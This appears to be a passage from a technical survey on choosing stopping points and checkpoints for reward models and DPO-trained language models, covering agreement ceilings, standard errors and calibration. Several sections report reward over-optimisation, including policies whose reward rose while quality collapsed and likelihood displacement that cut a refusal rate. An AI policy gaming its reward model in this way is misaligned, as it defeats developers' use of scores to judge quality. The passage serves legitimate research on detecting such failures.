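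Even the same person doesn't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated a total of 75 choices three days later and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one response much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. The gap is plausible, but with 46 and 29 choices in the two groups, it is only 1.4 standard errors.

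How a study treats ties can change its agreement rate more than the choice of judges does. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of AI judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time when ties counted as answers, and 82% to 91% when the calculation excluded items that either judge called a tie. In 63% of the disagreements between human annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), one annotator called a tie and the other made a definite choice. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that AI judges agreed 78% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39.

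Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, computed after they removed outlying judgments and the pairs with the largest disagreements. This value measures the consistency of the finished dataset and doesn't predict how often a new judge would agree with its labels.

### What disagreement does to the best possible score

Suppose a share p of judges would prefer response A. Two judges drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). The best expected Brier score on the pair is p(1 − p). Averaging over all pairs gives

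lowest attainable Brier score = (1 − agreement rate) / 2.

Agreement confines the other limits to a range. They reach one end of it when judges are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the other end when every pair is equally contested. The table gives the limits for two invented sets and for three of the measured rates, treating those rates as if every judge had to pick a side.

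| Held-out set | Agreement | Highest accuracy | Lowest log loss | Lowest Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair 75/25 | 62.5% | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.1875 |
| Half 95/5, half 55/45 | 70.5% | 0.75 | 0.443 | 0.1475 |
| Same person twice, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% | 0.68–0.80 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.16 |
| Experts, *GDPval* | 71% | 0.71–0.82 | 0.40–0.47 | 0.145 |
| Lawyerly tasks, *LegalRewardBench* | 80% | 0.80–0.89 | 0.28–0.35 | 0.10 |

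The two invented sets have the same accuracy ceiling, but their lowest possible log losses differ by 0.12. A developer who trains until log loss drops below 0.5 would never finish on the first set, where a perfect forecaster scores 0.562. On the second, a model could meet the target while still 0.05 above the lowest possible loss.

An absolute target is a poor stopping rule unless the developer has measured disagreement on the same kind of pairs. Comparing checkpoints on the same held-out set avoids this problem.

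The ceiling also changes how to read a judge's agreement rate. The GDPval grader is 5 points below the experts' agreement with each other, but a grader that always picked the response most experts prefer would agree with a single expert between 71% and 82% of the time. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on professional designers' comparisons of AI-generated graphic designs. The paper describes the model's 61.1% accuracy as approaching a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%, but it is less than halfway from the 50% that guessing would achieve to that ceiling.

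Ceilings estimated from a few judgments per pair are usually too high. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest achievable error from the share of labellers who choose each answer. If the true split is 75/25 on every pair, the average majority share is 81% with three judges and 78% with five, because small panels are often unanimous by chance. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows that as the number of labels grows, this bias can shrink much faster than earlier theory suggested, depending on how well separated the two classes are. The Brier formula above avoids the bias because it uses only the rate at which two independent judges agree. With 300 doubly judged pairs and 70% agreement, the resulting estimate has a standard error of 0.013.

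AI labels can make these limits look much lower. If a judge nearly always repeats its own answer, its labels contain little randomness, and a model could in principle predict them almost perfectly. But if that judge agrees with people only two thirds of the time, as in *DSArena*, a held-out score near zero would mostly show that the model had learned to predict that judge's labels.

### Standard errors for 1,300 pairs

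The standard error of a mean score is the standard deviation of the per-pair scores divided by the square root of the number of pairs. For an accuracy of 72% on 1,300 independent pairs, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,300), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 69.6% to 74.4%.

Overconfidence makes log loss much noisier. Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to the response it ranks higher and is right 75% of the time, like checkpoint 4 in the five-checkpoint example. Its log loss is 0.03 when it is right and 3.51 when it is wrong, so the standard deviation is 3.48 × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 1.51, and the standard error on 1,300 pairs is 0.042. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.9409, with a standard error of 0.011. Temperature scaling lowers the stated probability to 0.75 and the standard error of the log loss to about 0.013, so recalibrated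 losses are also easier to compare.

These figures assume the pairs are independent. Pairs that share a prompt usually aren't, because a model that misreads the prompt may get all of them wrong. With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the true standard error is 1.9 times the one calculated by assuming independence. *evalci* (2026) reports that allowing for repeated samples of the same item can more than triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

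### Comparing two checkpoints on the same pairs

Pairs that are hard for one checkpoint are mostly hard for another from the same run, so the two checkpoints' scores share much of their noise. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from the other's on each pair removes this shared noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that they can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing separate averages can.

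Checkpoints 2 and 3 from the earlier example have accuracies of 72% and 74%. Suppose checkpoint 3 alone is right on 52 of 1,300 pairs and checkpoint 2 alone on 26.

| Statistic | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Change | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.720 | 0.740 | +0.020 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Log loss | 0.611 | 0.614 | +0.002 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
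| Brier score | 0.2080 | 0.2045 | −0.0035 | 0.011 | 0.0045 |

The accuracy gain is 1.1 standard errors without pairing and 2.9 with it. The log losses remain indistinguishable. Their difference of 0.002 would reach two standard errors only with about 130,000 held-out pairs, and a difference that small hardly matters.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to choose the size of the held-out set. If two checkpoints disagree on 6% of pairs, the developer needs about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, and about 4,700 pairs for a one-point difference.

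When several pairs share a prompt, resampling gives an honest standard error for the difference:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each draw, take all of that prompt's pairs, with the scores of both checkpoints.
3. Compute the difference between the two mean scores. For recalibrated log loss, refit each checkpoint's constant k on the resampled pairs first.
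4. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the differences is the standard error.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also resamples whole questions, because different phrasings of a question are not independent. Even with this resampling, a prompt with 20 pairs counts 20 times as much as a prompt with one. Lin and colleagues avoid this by averaging within each prompt before averaging across prompts, which is better if the prompts with many pairs aren't more important than the others.

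Economists and meteorologists use the Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995, to compare forecasters. It divides the mean difference in score by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe this as "essentially amounting to computing a robust t-statistic". *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) applies the test to proper scores, so it can be used with log loss and the Brier score.

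The test is distinctive because it allows for dependence over time. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) compares daily forecasts that each cover seven days. Forecasts up to six days apart overlap, so the variance estimate has to include the correlations between them. Held-out pairs have no time order, but pairs that share a prompt overlap in a similar way, so the natural version of the test for preference data is the paired comparison with resampling by prompt. It accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of held-out pairs. A second training run with a different random seed might reach its best checkpoint at a different step.

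### The best of many checkpoints

The checkpoint with the best held-out score is likely to have had some luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by noise. The best of 20 independent draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The paired standard errors in the table imply that each checkpoint's own noise is about 0.5 points of accuracy and 0.008 of log loss. The winner would therefore look about 0.9 points more accurate than it is, and its log loss would look about 0.015 too low. The real effect is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints have correlated noise and checkpoints differ in quality.

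An unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint requires pairs that weren't used to choose it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* uses splits of typical size. Its split of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged comparisons, has 53,748 training pairs, 5,375 validation pairs and 1,728 test pairs. Its HelpSteer3 test set has only 915 pairs, which gives a measured accuracy of 72% a standard error of about 1.5 points.

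Significance tests also need adjusting when there are many checkpoints. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired and clustered comparisons to any number of models, treating the questions as random effects. Mandujano Reyes tested the approach on six models and 1,497 shared questions, and concludes that claims about pairwise rankings are justified only after accounting for both pairing and the number of comparisons. Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs. Under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, a difference must reach about 3.65 standard errors to be significant, and the two-point accuracy gain in the table would fall short of that.

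The developer can still keep checkpoint 3, since without other information the checkpoint with the best score is the best guess. But when the difference between two checkpoints is within the noise, the statistic gives little reason to prefer either, so the developer can choose on other grounds. A common convention is to keep the earliest checkpoint whose score is within one standard error of the best. In a preference run, this limits how far the model moves from its starting point, though it can discard a small real gain in ranking.

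### Spacing, patience and minimum improvement

A patience rule for ending a run has three settings: how often to evaluate, how many evaluations without an improvement to accept, and how large a gain counts as an improvement.

Suppose the true log loss falls by 0.005 between evaluations, while the paired standard error is 0.011. The next evaluation will look no better than the current one about 33% of the time, so a patience of 1 will often end a run that is still improving. If each checkpoint's noise is independent, the chance that none of the next three looks better than the current one is about 4%. This risk recurs throughout the run, so even a patience of 3 isn't especially cautious here.

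Patience is measured in evaluations, so the number of training steps it allows depends on their spacing. In the 120-step job described earlier, evaluations were 12 steps apart and a patience of 2 allowed 24 steps without improvement. Evaluating every 6 steps with the same patience would allow only 12, and the true change between evaluations would also be smaller relative to the noise. A developer who halves the spacing should at least double the patience. Frequent evaluation still gives the developer more checkpoints to choose from if they save one each time.

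Requiring a minimum improvement stops tiny lucky gains from prolonging a run, but it can also end a run that is improving slowly and steadily. With a minimum of 0.01 and real gains of 0.005 per evaluation, the run stops if the software updates its best score after every gain, because no single gain reaches 0.01. If the software updates its best score only after a gain of at least 0.01, two small gains together reach the minimum and reset the count. Anyone setting a minimum above zero needs to know which rule the software uses.

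### A direct test of stopping and selecting

In *Don't stop me now* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues compared patience-based stopping with choosing among all checkpoints. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, varying the number of parameters from 0.3 to 50 times the number of training examples. They also trained a ResNet-50, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories.

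The three training losses were log loss, PolyLoss and C-Loss. PolyLoss here adds a penalty proportional to the probability missing from the right answer, and C-Loss is bounded, which limits how much any single mistake can add to the loss. They chose checkpoints by each of these losses on validation data, or directly by the target metric. This was accuracy, macro-F1 (which gives every class equal weight) or the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all the entries in the table of right and wrong predictions.

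Apicella and colleagues let every run go to its full length and then worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have stopped it, so both procedures were applied to the same checkpoints. They measured the relative gap between the chosen checkpoint's test result and the best test result anywhere in the run. The table gives the 95th percentile of that gap, in percent, for networks trained on log loss, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones.

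| Data and target | All checkpoints, by log loss | By C-Loss | By target | Early stopping, by log loss | By C-Loss | By target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5 | 19.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2 | 21.8 | 17.1 | 33.5 | 38.7 | 43.4 |
| Tabular, Matthews | 16.5 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 18.5 | 27.9 | 32.4 |
| Images, accuracy | 18.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 18.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
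| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Images, Matthews | 8.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

On the tabular data, the target metric was the best of these criteria when all checkpoints were available and the worst when it also decided when to stop training. For macro-F1, its gap rose from 17.1% with all checkpoints available to 43.4% with early stopping, while the gap for log loss rose only from 31.2% to 33.5%. Under early stopping, validating with the training loss gave the smallest gaps for macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient with all three training losses. This advantage mostly disappeared when all checkpoints were available.

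The image results were quite different. Log loss did equally badly under both procedures, so the problem was its ranking of the checkpoints, not a premature stop. C-Loss did well under both. These results fit the evidence that confident mistakes can raise log loss while accuracy is still improving. They are also mildly encouraging for the Brier score, which is bounded like C-Loss, but the two are different functions and the experiment did not test the Brier score.

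Training on C-Loss produced the worst failures. When the target was macro-F1 on images, selecting the checkpoint by macro-F1 gave a gap of 3.7% with all checkpoints available and 97.2% with early stopping. Early stopping on log loss gave a similar gap of 96.5%.

The patience setting probably explains part of the damage. Twenty epochs is a thousandth of a 20,000-epoch run. A tabular dataset with 1,000 rows leaves 135 for validation, so accuracy can move only in steps of 0.7 points, and the rule doesn't count an equal score as an improvement. Accuracy could easily stay flat for 20 epochs while the network was still learning. Log loss is less likely to stay flat because it changes with every small shift in the probabilities. In a preference run with 20 evaluations, a patience of 3 covers a much larger share of the run, 15%, and 1,300 held-out pairs let accuracy move in steps of 0.08 points.

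The gaps are also exaggerated, because the best test result in a long run is partly luck and even an ideal rule would fall short of it. Apicella and colleagues tested no transformers or language tasks, kept patience fixed, and didn't vary the size of the validation set separately. Their results don't identify the best statistic for preference training, but they give a developer good reason to choose the stopping signal separately from the statistic that ranks the saved checkpoints, and to finish the planned run if they can spare the computing time.

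## Choosing when to stop a reward model

Developers use reward models for several jobs that depend on different properties of the scores. Picking the best of several responses requires only that the scores rank them correctly. Training a policy also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and discarding doubtful labels requires trustworthy probabilities. A flaw that makes a checkpoint useless for one job can be harmless for another, so developers should choose the held-out statistic based on the job.

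### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the response with the highest score. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores, such as multiplying them all by the same positive constant, doesn't change which response scores highest. The function can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the method never compares scores across prompts.

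Uniform overconfidence therefore does no harm in best-of-n. Checkpoint 4 in the five-checkpoint example had a worse raw log loss than a constant forecast of 0.5, but it would work as well as a recalibrated copy of itself.

Pairwise accuracy also depends only on order, so it suits this job better than raw log loss does. But it counts every pair equally, whereas best-of-n depends only on which response comes first. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. A reward model that always puts the best response first and orders the other 15 at random ranks only 56% of the pairs correctly on average, while one that puts the worst response first and orders the other 15 perfectly ranks 87.5% correctly.

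Overrating a few bad responses does more harm as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on up to 32 candidate answers per problem in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, and saw many of the models over-optimise on coding problems.

A statistic closer to the reward model's job is the share of prompts on which it ranks the best of several responses first. Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this statistic. Each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%.

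### Scale and beta in reinforcement learning

When a reward model trains a policy, the sizes of the gaps matter too. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c turns the policy's objective, average reward minus beta times KL divergence, into

c × average reward − beta × KL = c × [average reward − (beta / c) × KL].

The c outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward model's scores by c leads to the same best policy as keeping the original scores and dividing beta by c.

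Suppose the reference policy generates two responses equally often, and the better one scores 1 point higher. At a beta of 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(1/0.5), or 7.4, and generates it 88% of the time. If a later checkpoint doubles the gap, the better response's share rises to 98%. Doubling beta to 1 brings it back to 88%.

A developer who tunes beta separately for each reward model therefore corrects uniform overconfidence, even without noticing it. Comparing checkpoints at one fixed beta is less fair, because a checkpoint whose margins are three times as large in effect trains its policy with a third of the KL penalty. If that policy over-optimises, the cause may be the scale of the checkpoint's scores rather than their order. Multiplying each checkpoint's scores by its own constant k from temperature scaling before the comparison removes this difference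 in scale.

The equivalence holds for the best policy, but a real run may stop well before reaching it. Scaling up the rewards and beta together leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the gradient larger, so the learning rate also matters. Some algorithms remove the reward scale. The widely used GRPO, in its original form, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation.

### Errors that vary with the prompt or the response

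Other errors don't cancel as completely. The table shows how several kinds of error affect each job, and whether two held-out statistics respond to them.

| Error in the scores | Best-of-n | KL-regularised training | Accuracy | Recalibrated log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive constant multiplies every score | No effect | Same as a different beta | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A constant added to all responses to a prompt | No effect | No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged |
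| A different multiplier for each type of prompt | No effect | A different beta for each type | Unchanged | Changes |
| High scores stretched more than low ones | No effect | Too much weight on the top responses | Unchanged | Changes |
| A bonus for one type of response | Can change the pick | Pushes the policy towards that type | Can change | Changes |

Recalibrated log loss suits reinforcement learning better than accuracy does. It responds to every error in the table whose effect on training is not equivalent to changing beta, while accuracy responds only to the kind of error that can change a best-of-n pick.

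The checkpoint described earlier gives its choice a probability of 0.80 on every pair but is right on 90% of coding pairs and 60% of creative ones, so its multiplier differs by prompt type. Its margins are 0.63 times the correct size for coding and 3.4 times for creative writing. Training a policy on it is like using 1.6 times the intended beta for coding and 0.3 times for creative writing. The policy would therefore move too far on creative writing prompts, where the reward model is least reliable.

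A bonus for one type of response can do more damage. Suppose judges are indifferent between lists and prose, the reference policy writes each half the time, and the reward model scores lists 0.5 higher. On pairs that contrast the two, its expected log loss is 0.724, only 0.03 above the best possible 0.693. But at a beta of 0.1, the best policy for this reward model writes lists 99.3% of the time. A reward model with a small average error on existing responses can have a large one on responses from a policy trained against it.

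A developer can look for such errors by taking the held-out pairs that contrast a list with prose and comparing the average predicted probability that the list wins with how often it won. The same check works for response length or any other feature a policy could easily exaggerate.

### Uses that need a probability

Some uses of a reward model compare its probabilities with a fixed threshold. A developer might clean a preference dataset by deleting every pair whose recorded label has less than a 5% chance according to the reward model. Checkpoint 4 gives a 97% chance to every response it picks, and its picks match the recorded label 75% of the time. The other quarter of the labels would each get a 3% chance, so the filter would delete them. After temperature scaling, those labels have a 25% chance and the filter keeps them all. The same problem affects abstention, where a system makes a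 choice only if the reward model's probability is high enough.

A developer doesn't always need probabilities. If the budget covers human review of 10% of the pairs, the developer can send reviewers the 10% with margins closest to zero, and the scale of the margins again doesn't matter.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They converted each model's scores for four responses into probabilities that each response was the correct one. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

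Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. If several models are all 95% confident and their accuracies range from 60% to 85%, the most accurate one is automatically the best calibrated. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of miscalibration on trained policies to future work.

### Accuracy and the policies that result

Frick and colleagues ran an early direct test of which statistics predict a policy's quality, though the models they used are now old. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had nine reward models score them. They then trained one policy per reward model with DPO and collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the policies' answers without knowing which model had written them.

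Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of the policies' ratings. Scoring each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt, instead of its average accuracy, gave the highest correlation, 0.80. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall barely predicted the policies' ratings.

This doesn't show that calibration is unimportant. For each prompt in the DPO data, the preferred response was the highest-scoring one, and the rejected response had a randomly drawn rank. The training data therefore depended only on the order of the scores, so miscalibration that preserved the order could not have affected the policies. Frick and colleagues also report a Brier score, but they computed it against a ranking of language models, so we can infer little from it about the per-pair Brier score.

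Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 responses to each prompt, with prompts drawn from seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses selected.

They also used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies against 17 of the reward models. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a DPO model trained on similar preference data averaged 60.3.

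| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 5 with a different base model or different training prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The third group includes the most accurate reward models, and three of them performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but the policies trained with them did worse than those in the first group. Once a reward model was reasonably accurate, its fit with the policy mattered more for PPO than its accuracy did.

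Checkpoints from one run share their base model and training data, so the first group is the best guide to them. In that group, benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but scores after PPO spanned only 1.2. Even for best-of-16, the correlation among the nine models is 0.72, and it drops to 0.35 without the weakest. The figure of 0.87 comes from reward models of widely varying quality, so it is weak evidence for choosing between two similar checkpoints.

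### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why an accurate reward model can still train a policy badly. Reinforcement learning compares responses that the current policy is likely to write. If the reward model gives all of these nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if it ranks them perfectly.

They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. They prove a lower bound on the time the policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount. With other factors fixed, the bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the initial variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

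Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. Training is fast in the second case because the reward model gives a single good response a much higher score than everything else. This is an extreme case, and they stress that accurate reward models aren't inherently bad for training.

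In their main experiment, an existing reward model stood in for the true human preference. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. Four of the six are shown here.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
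|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one epoch of policy training, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With so few reward models, one of them artificial, the exact values could easily change with a different set.

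This does not by itself justify choosing the checkpoint with the largest margins, because reward variance also depends on scale. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², so Razin and colleagues normalised all the reward models to a common scale before comparing them. An overconfident late checkpoint has a higher normalised variance only if it also separates the policy's own responses better relative to its other scores. Mean margin can't be used to distinguish this better separation from overconfidence alone.

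A reward model with high variance also needs to be accurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise as much. Accuracy matters more in long runs, where the true reward can start to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

A developer can measure normalised variance without new labels by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy. The results also suggest that some held-out pairs should consist of the policy's own responses. Of the trained reward models in the table, the one with the highest accuracy on other models' responses was the worst at ranking the policy's.

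### Correct choices for bad reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write an explanation before naming the better response, in *R-Align*. Two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, with scores of 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, for example. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward rose throughout.

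The models differed more in their explanations than in their choices. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then defined a score that counts a judgement only when both the choice and the reasons are right. This score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average quality of the resulting policies, while ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.366.

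These correlations come from only seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for most of the difference between them. For the other six, the published HelpSteer3 scores give a correlation of 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for accuracy. Two of those six were also trained to do well on the stricter score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that accuracy is a poor guide in general, but better evidence that accuracy can fail to predict a disastrous result, which is what a developer most needs to foresee.

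An ordinary reward model outputs a number without reasons, so this stricter score can't be computed for it. The nearest substitute is the check for response types described above, because a model that rewards the list format itself will overpredict how often lists win.

### One epoch or several

Many developers train reward models for exactly one epoch. Malik and colleagues say the usual reason is to avoid overfitting, and cite the reports on OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023), among others, as examples of the practice. They also cite several newer projects that got strong results with two or more epochs. Lin and colleagues still used one epoch for all 60 reward models in their 2026 experiment.

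How often a reward model trains on each response in one epoch depends on how the pairs were made. It trains on each response once if every prompt has a single pair, but eight times if the pairs come from a ranking of nine responses.

Malik and colleagues compared one, two and three epochs. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2, where "Tulu" as a base model means Tulu 3 8B SFT.

| Base model | Training data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
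|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two epochs did best in four of the five settings. At the highest learning rate, every extra epoch lowered the score. A rule about the number of epochs is therefore of little use unless it also specifies the learning rate. One epoch is at best a reasonable default for a developer who can't evaluate checkpoints.

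The damage from overtraining also depended on how the reward model was used. At the highest learning rate, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the benchmark score by 5.8 points and the best-of-16 result by 3.5, but the PPO result by only 0.5. Two reward models with the same listed settings gave PPO results 0.8 points apart, so the 0.5-point drop could easily be noise.

### Evidence from checkpoints

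Most of these experiments compare reward models that differ in data, base model or training settings. Little research directly addresses how to choose between checkpoints of one run.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how reward models favour long responses, trained its reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. Accuracy did not fall significantly in runs continued to five epochs. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer epoch 2 to epoch 5, even though margins, and with them log loss, may have changed a lot between the two.

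*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports on several 44-million-parameter reward models, each trained for five epochs, whose final validation losses differed slightly. The model with the highest loss did not over-optimise under best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did. This comparison is between separate runs, but it suggests that small differences in held-out loss can't predict how a reward model will behave when a search exploits its errors.

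*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) comes closest to the developer's question. It describes PPO training of T5 language models of three sizes, using reward models that differed in accuracy and number of training steps. At all three sizes, the best policies came from reward models with moderate accuracy and an intermediate amount of training. The paper attributes this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models, though reward variance could also explain it. The language models are small by current standards, and the paper compares the best-performing instances, which makes the results more dependent on luck.

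Training a policy with every checkpoint usually takes too much compute, but a best-of-n test does not. The developer samples 16 responses from the policy for each of a few hundred prompts, finds the response that each shortlisted checkpoint scores highest, and asks a trusted judge to compare those responses. Neighbouring checkpoints often give the same response the highest score, so the judge needs to look only at the prompts where the top responses differ.

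## Choosing when to stop a language model trained directly on preferences

Held-out pairs test a reward model on its actual task, scoring responses. A policy trained with DPO has to write responses, but the pairs contain only existing ones, which usually come from other models or an earlier version of the policy. The policy in training might never produce either response in a pair. In UltraFeedback, for example, four language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers.

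### Where the probability goes

When the margin between the two responses in a preference pair grows while both become less likely, other responses must gain the probability they lose, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one.

| Answer | Probability before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Third answer, not in the pair | 0.20 | 0.79 |

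At a beta of 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.30, the log loss falls from 0.693 to 0.555, the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.18, and the pair counts as correctly ranked. All four held-out statistics improve, but the policy now gives the third answer 79% of the time, and none of these statistics depends on whether that answer is good.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raises the probability of "Yes". They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both responses were often refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They trace the displacement to pairs whose two responses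 have similar internal representations in the model, and found that removing such pairs from the training data reduced it.

Displacement isn't always harmful, since the answer that gains probability might be better than both responses in the pair. When the logged log-probability of the preferred responses falls, a developer can infer only that the policy is moving towards other text, and has to sample from the policy to see what that text is.

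In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the same limitation in terms of the training objective. They show that DPO can be read as optimising the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as reinforcement learning, but summed over only the two responses in each pair instead of everything the policy might write. The labels on those two responses are real human or AI judgements, an advantage over a learned reward model, but they constrain the policy's other possible responses only indirectly.

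### Over-optimisation in DPO runs

Early experience with DPO suggested that overfitting might not matter much. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter model that ranked its training pairs perfectly after one epoch of DPO but got its best results on two chat benchmarks after three. However, when the earlier supervised stage had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

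In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using DPO and two related methods. As the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, often before the end of the first epoch. For DPO, they found little relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate.

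The size of the decline varies in more recent experiments. Barla and colleagues ran DPO on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, a beta of 0.1 and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. After each epoch, they used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare the policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of the starting model. For all three models, the win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped markedly.

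Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, saw steeper falls in smaller models. They too measured win rates against the starting model, adjusted for length and averaged over two AI judges. At a beta of 0.01, the win rate fell from 71.8% after one epoch to 53.2% after five for a 360-million-parameter model, and from about 44.7% to 11.8% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

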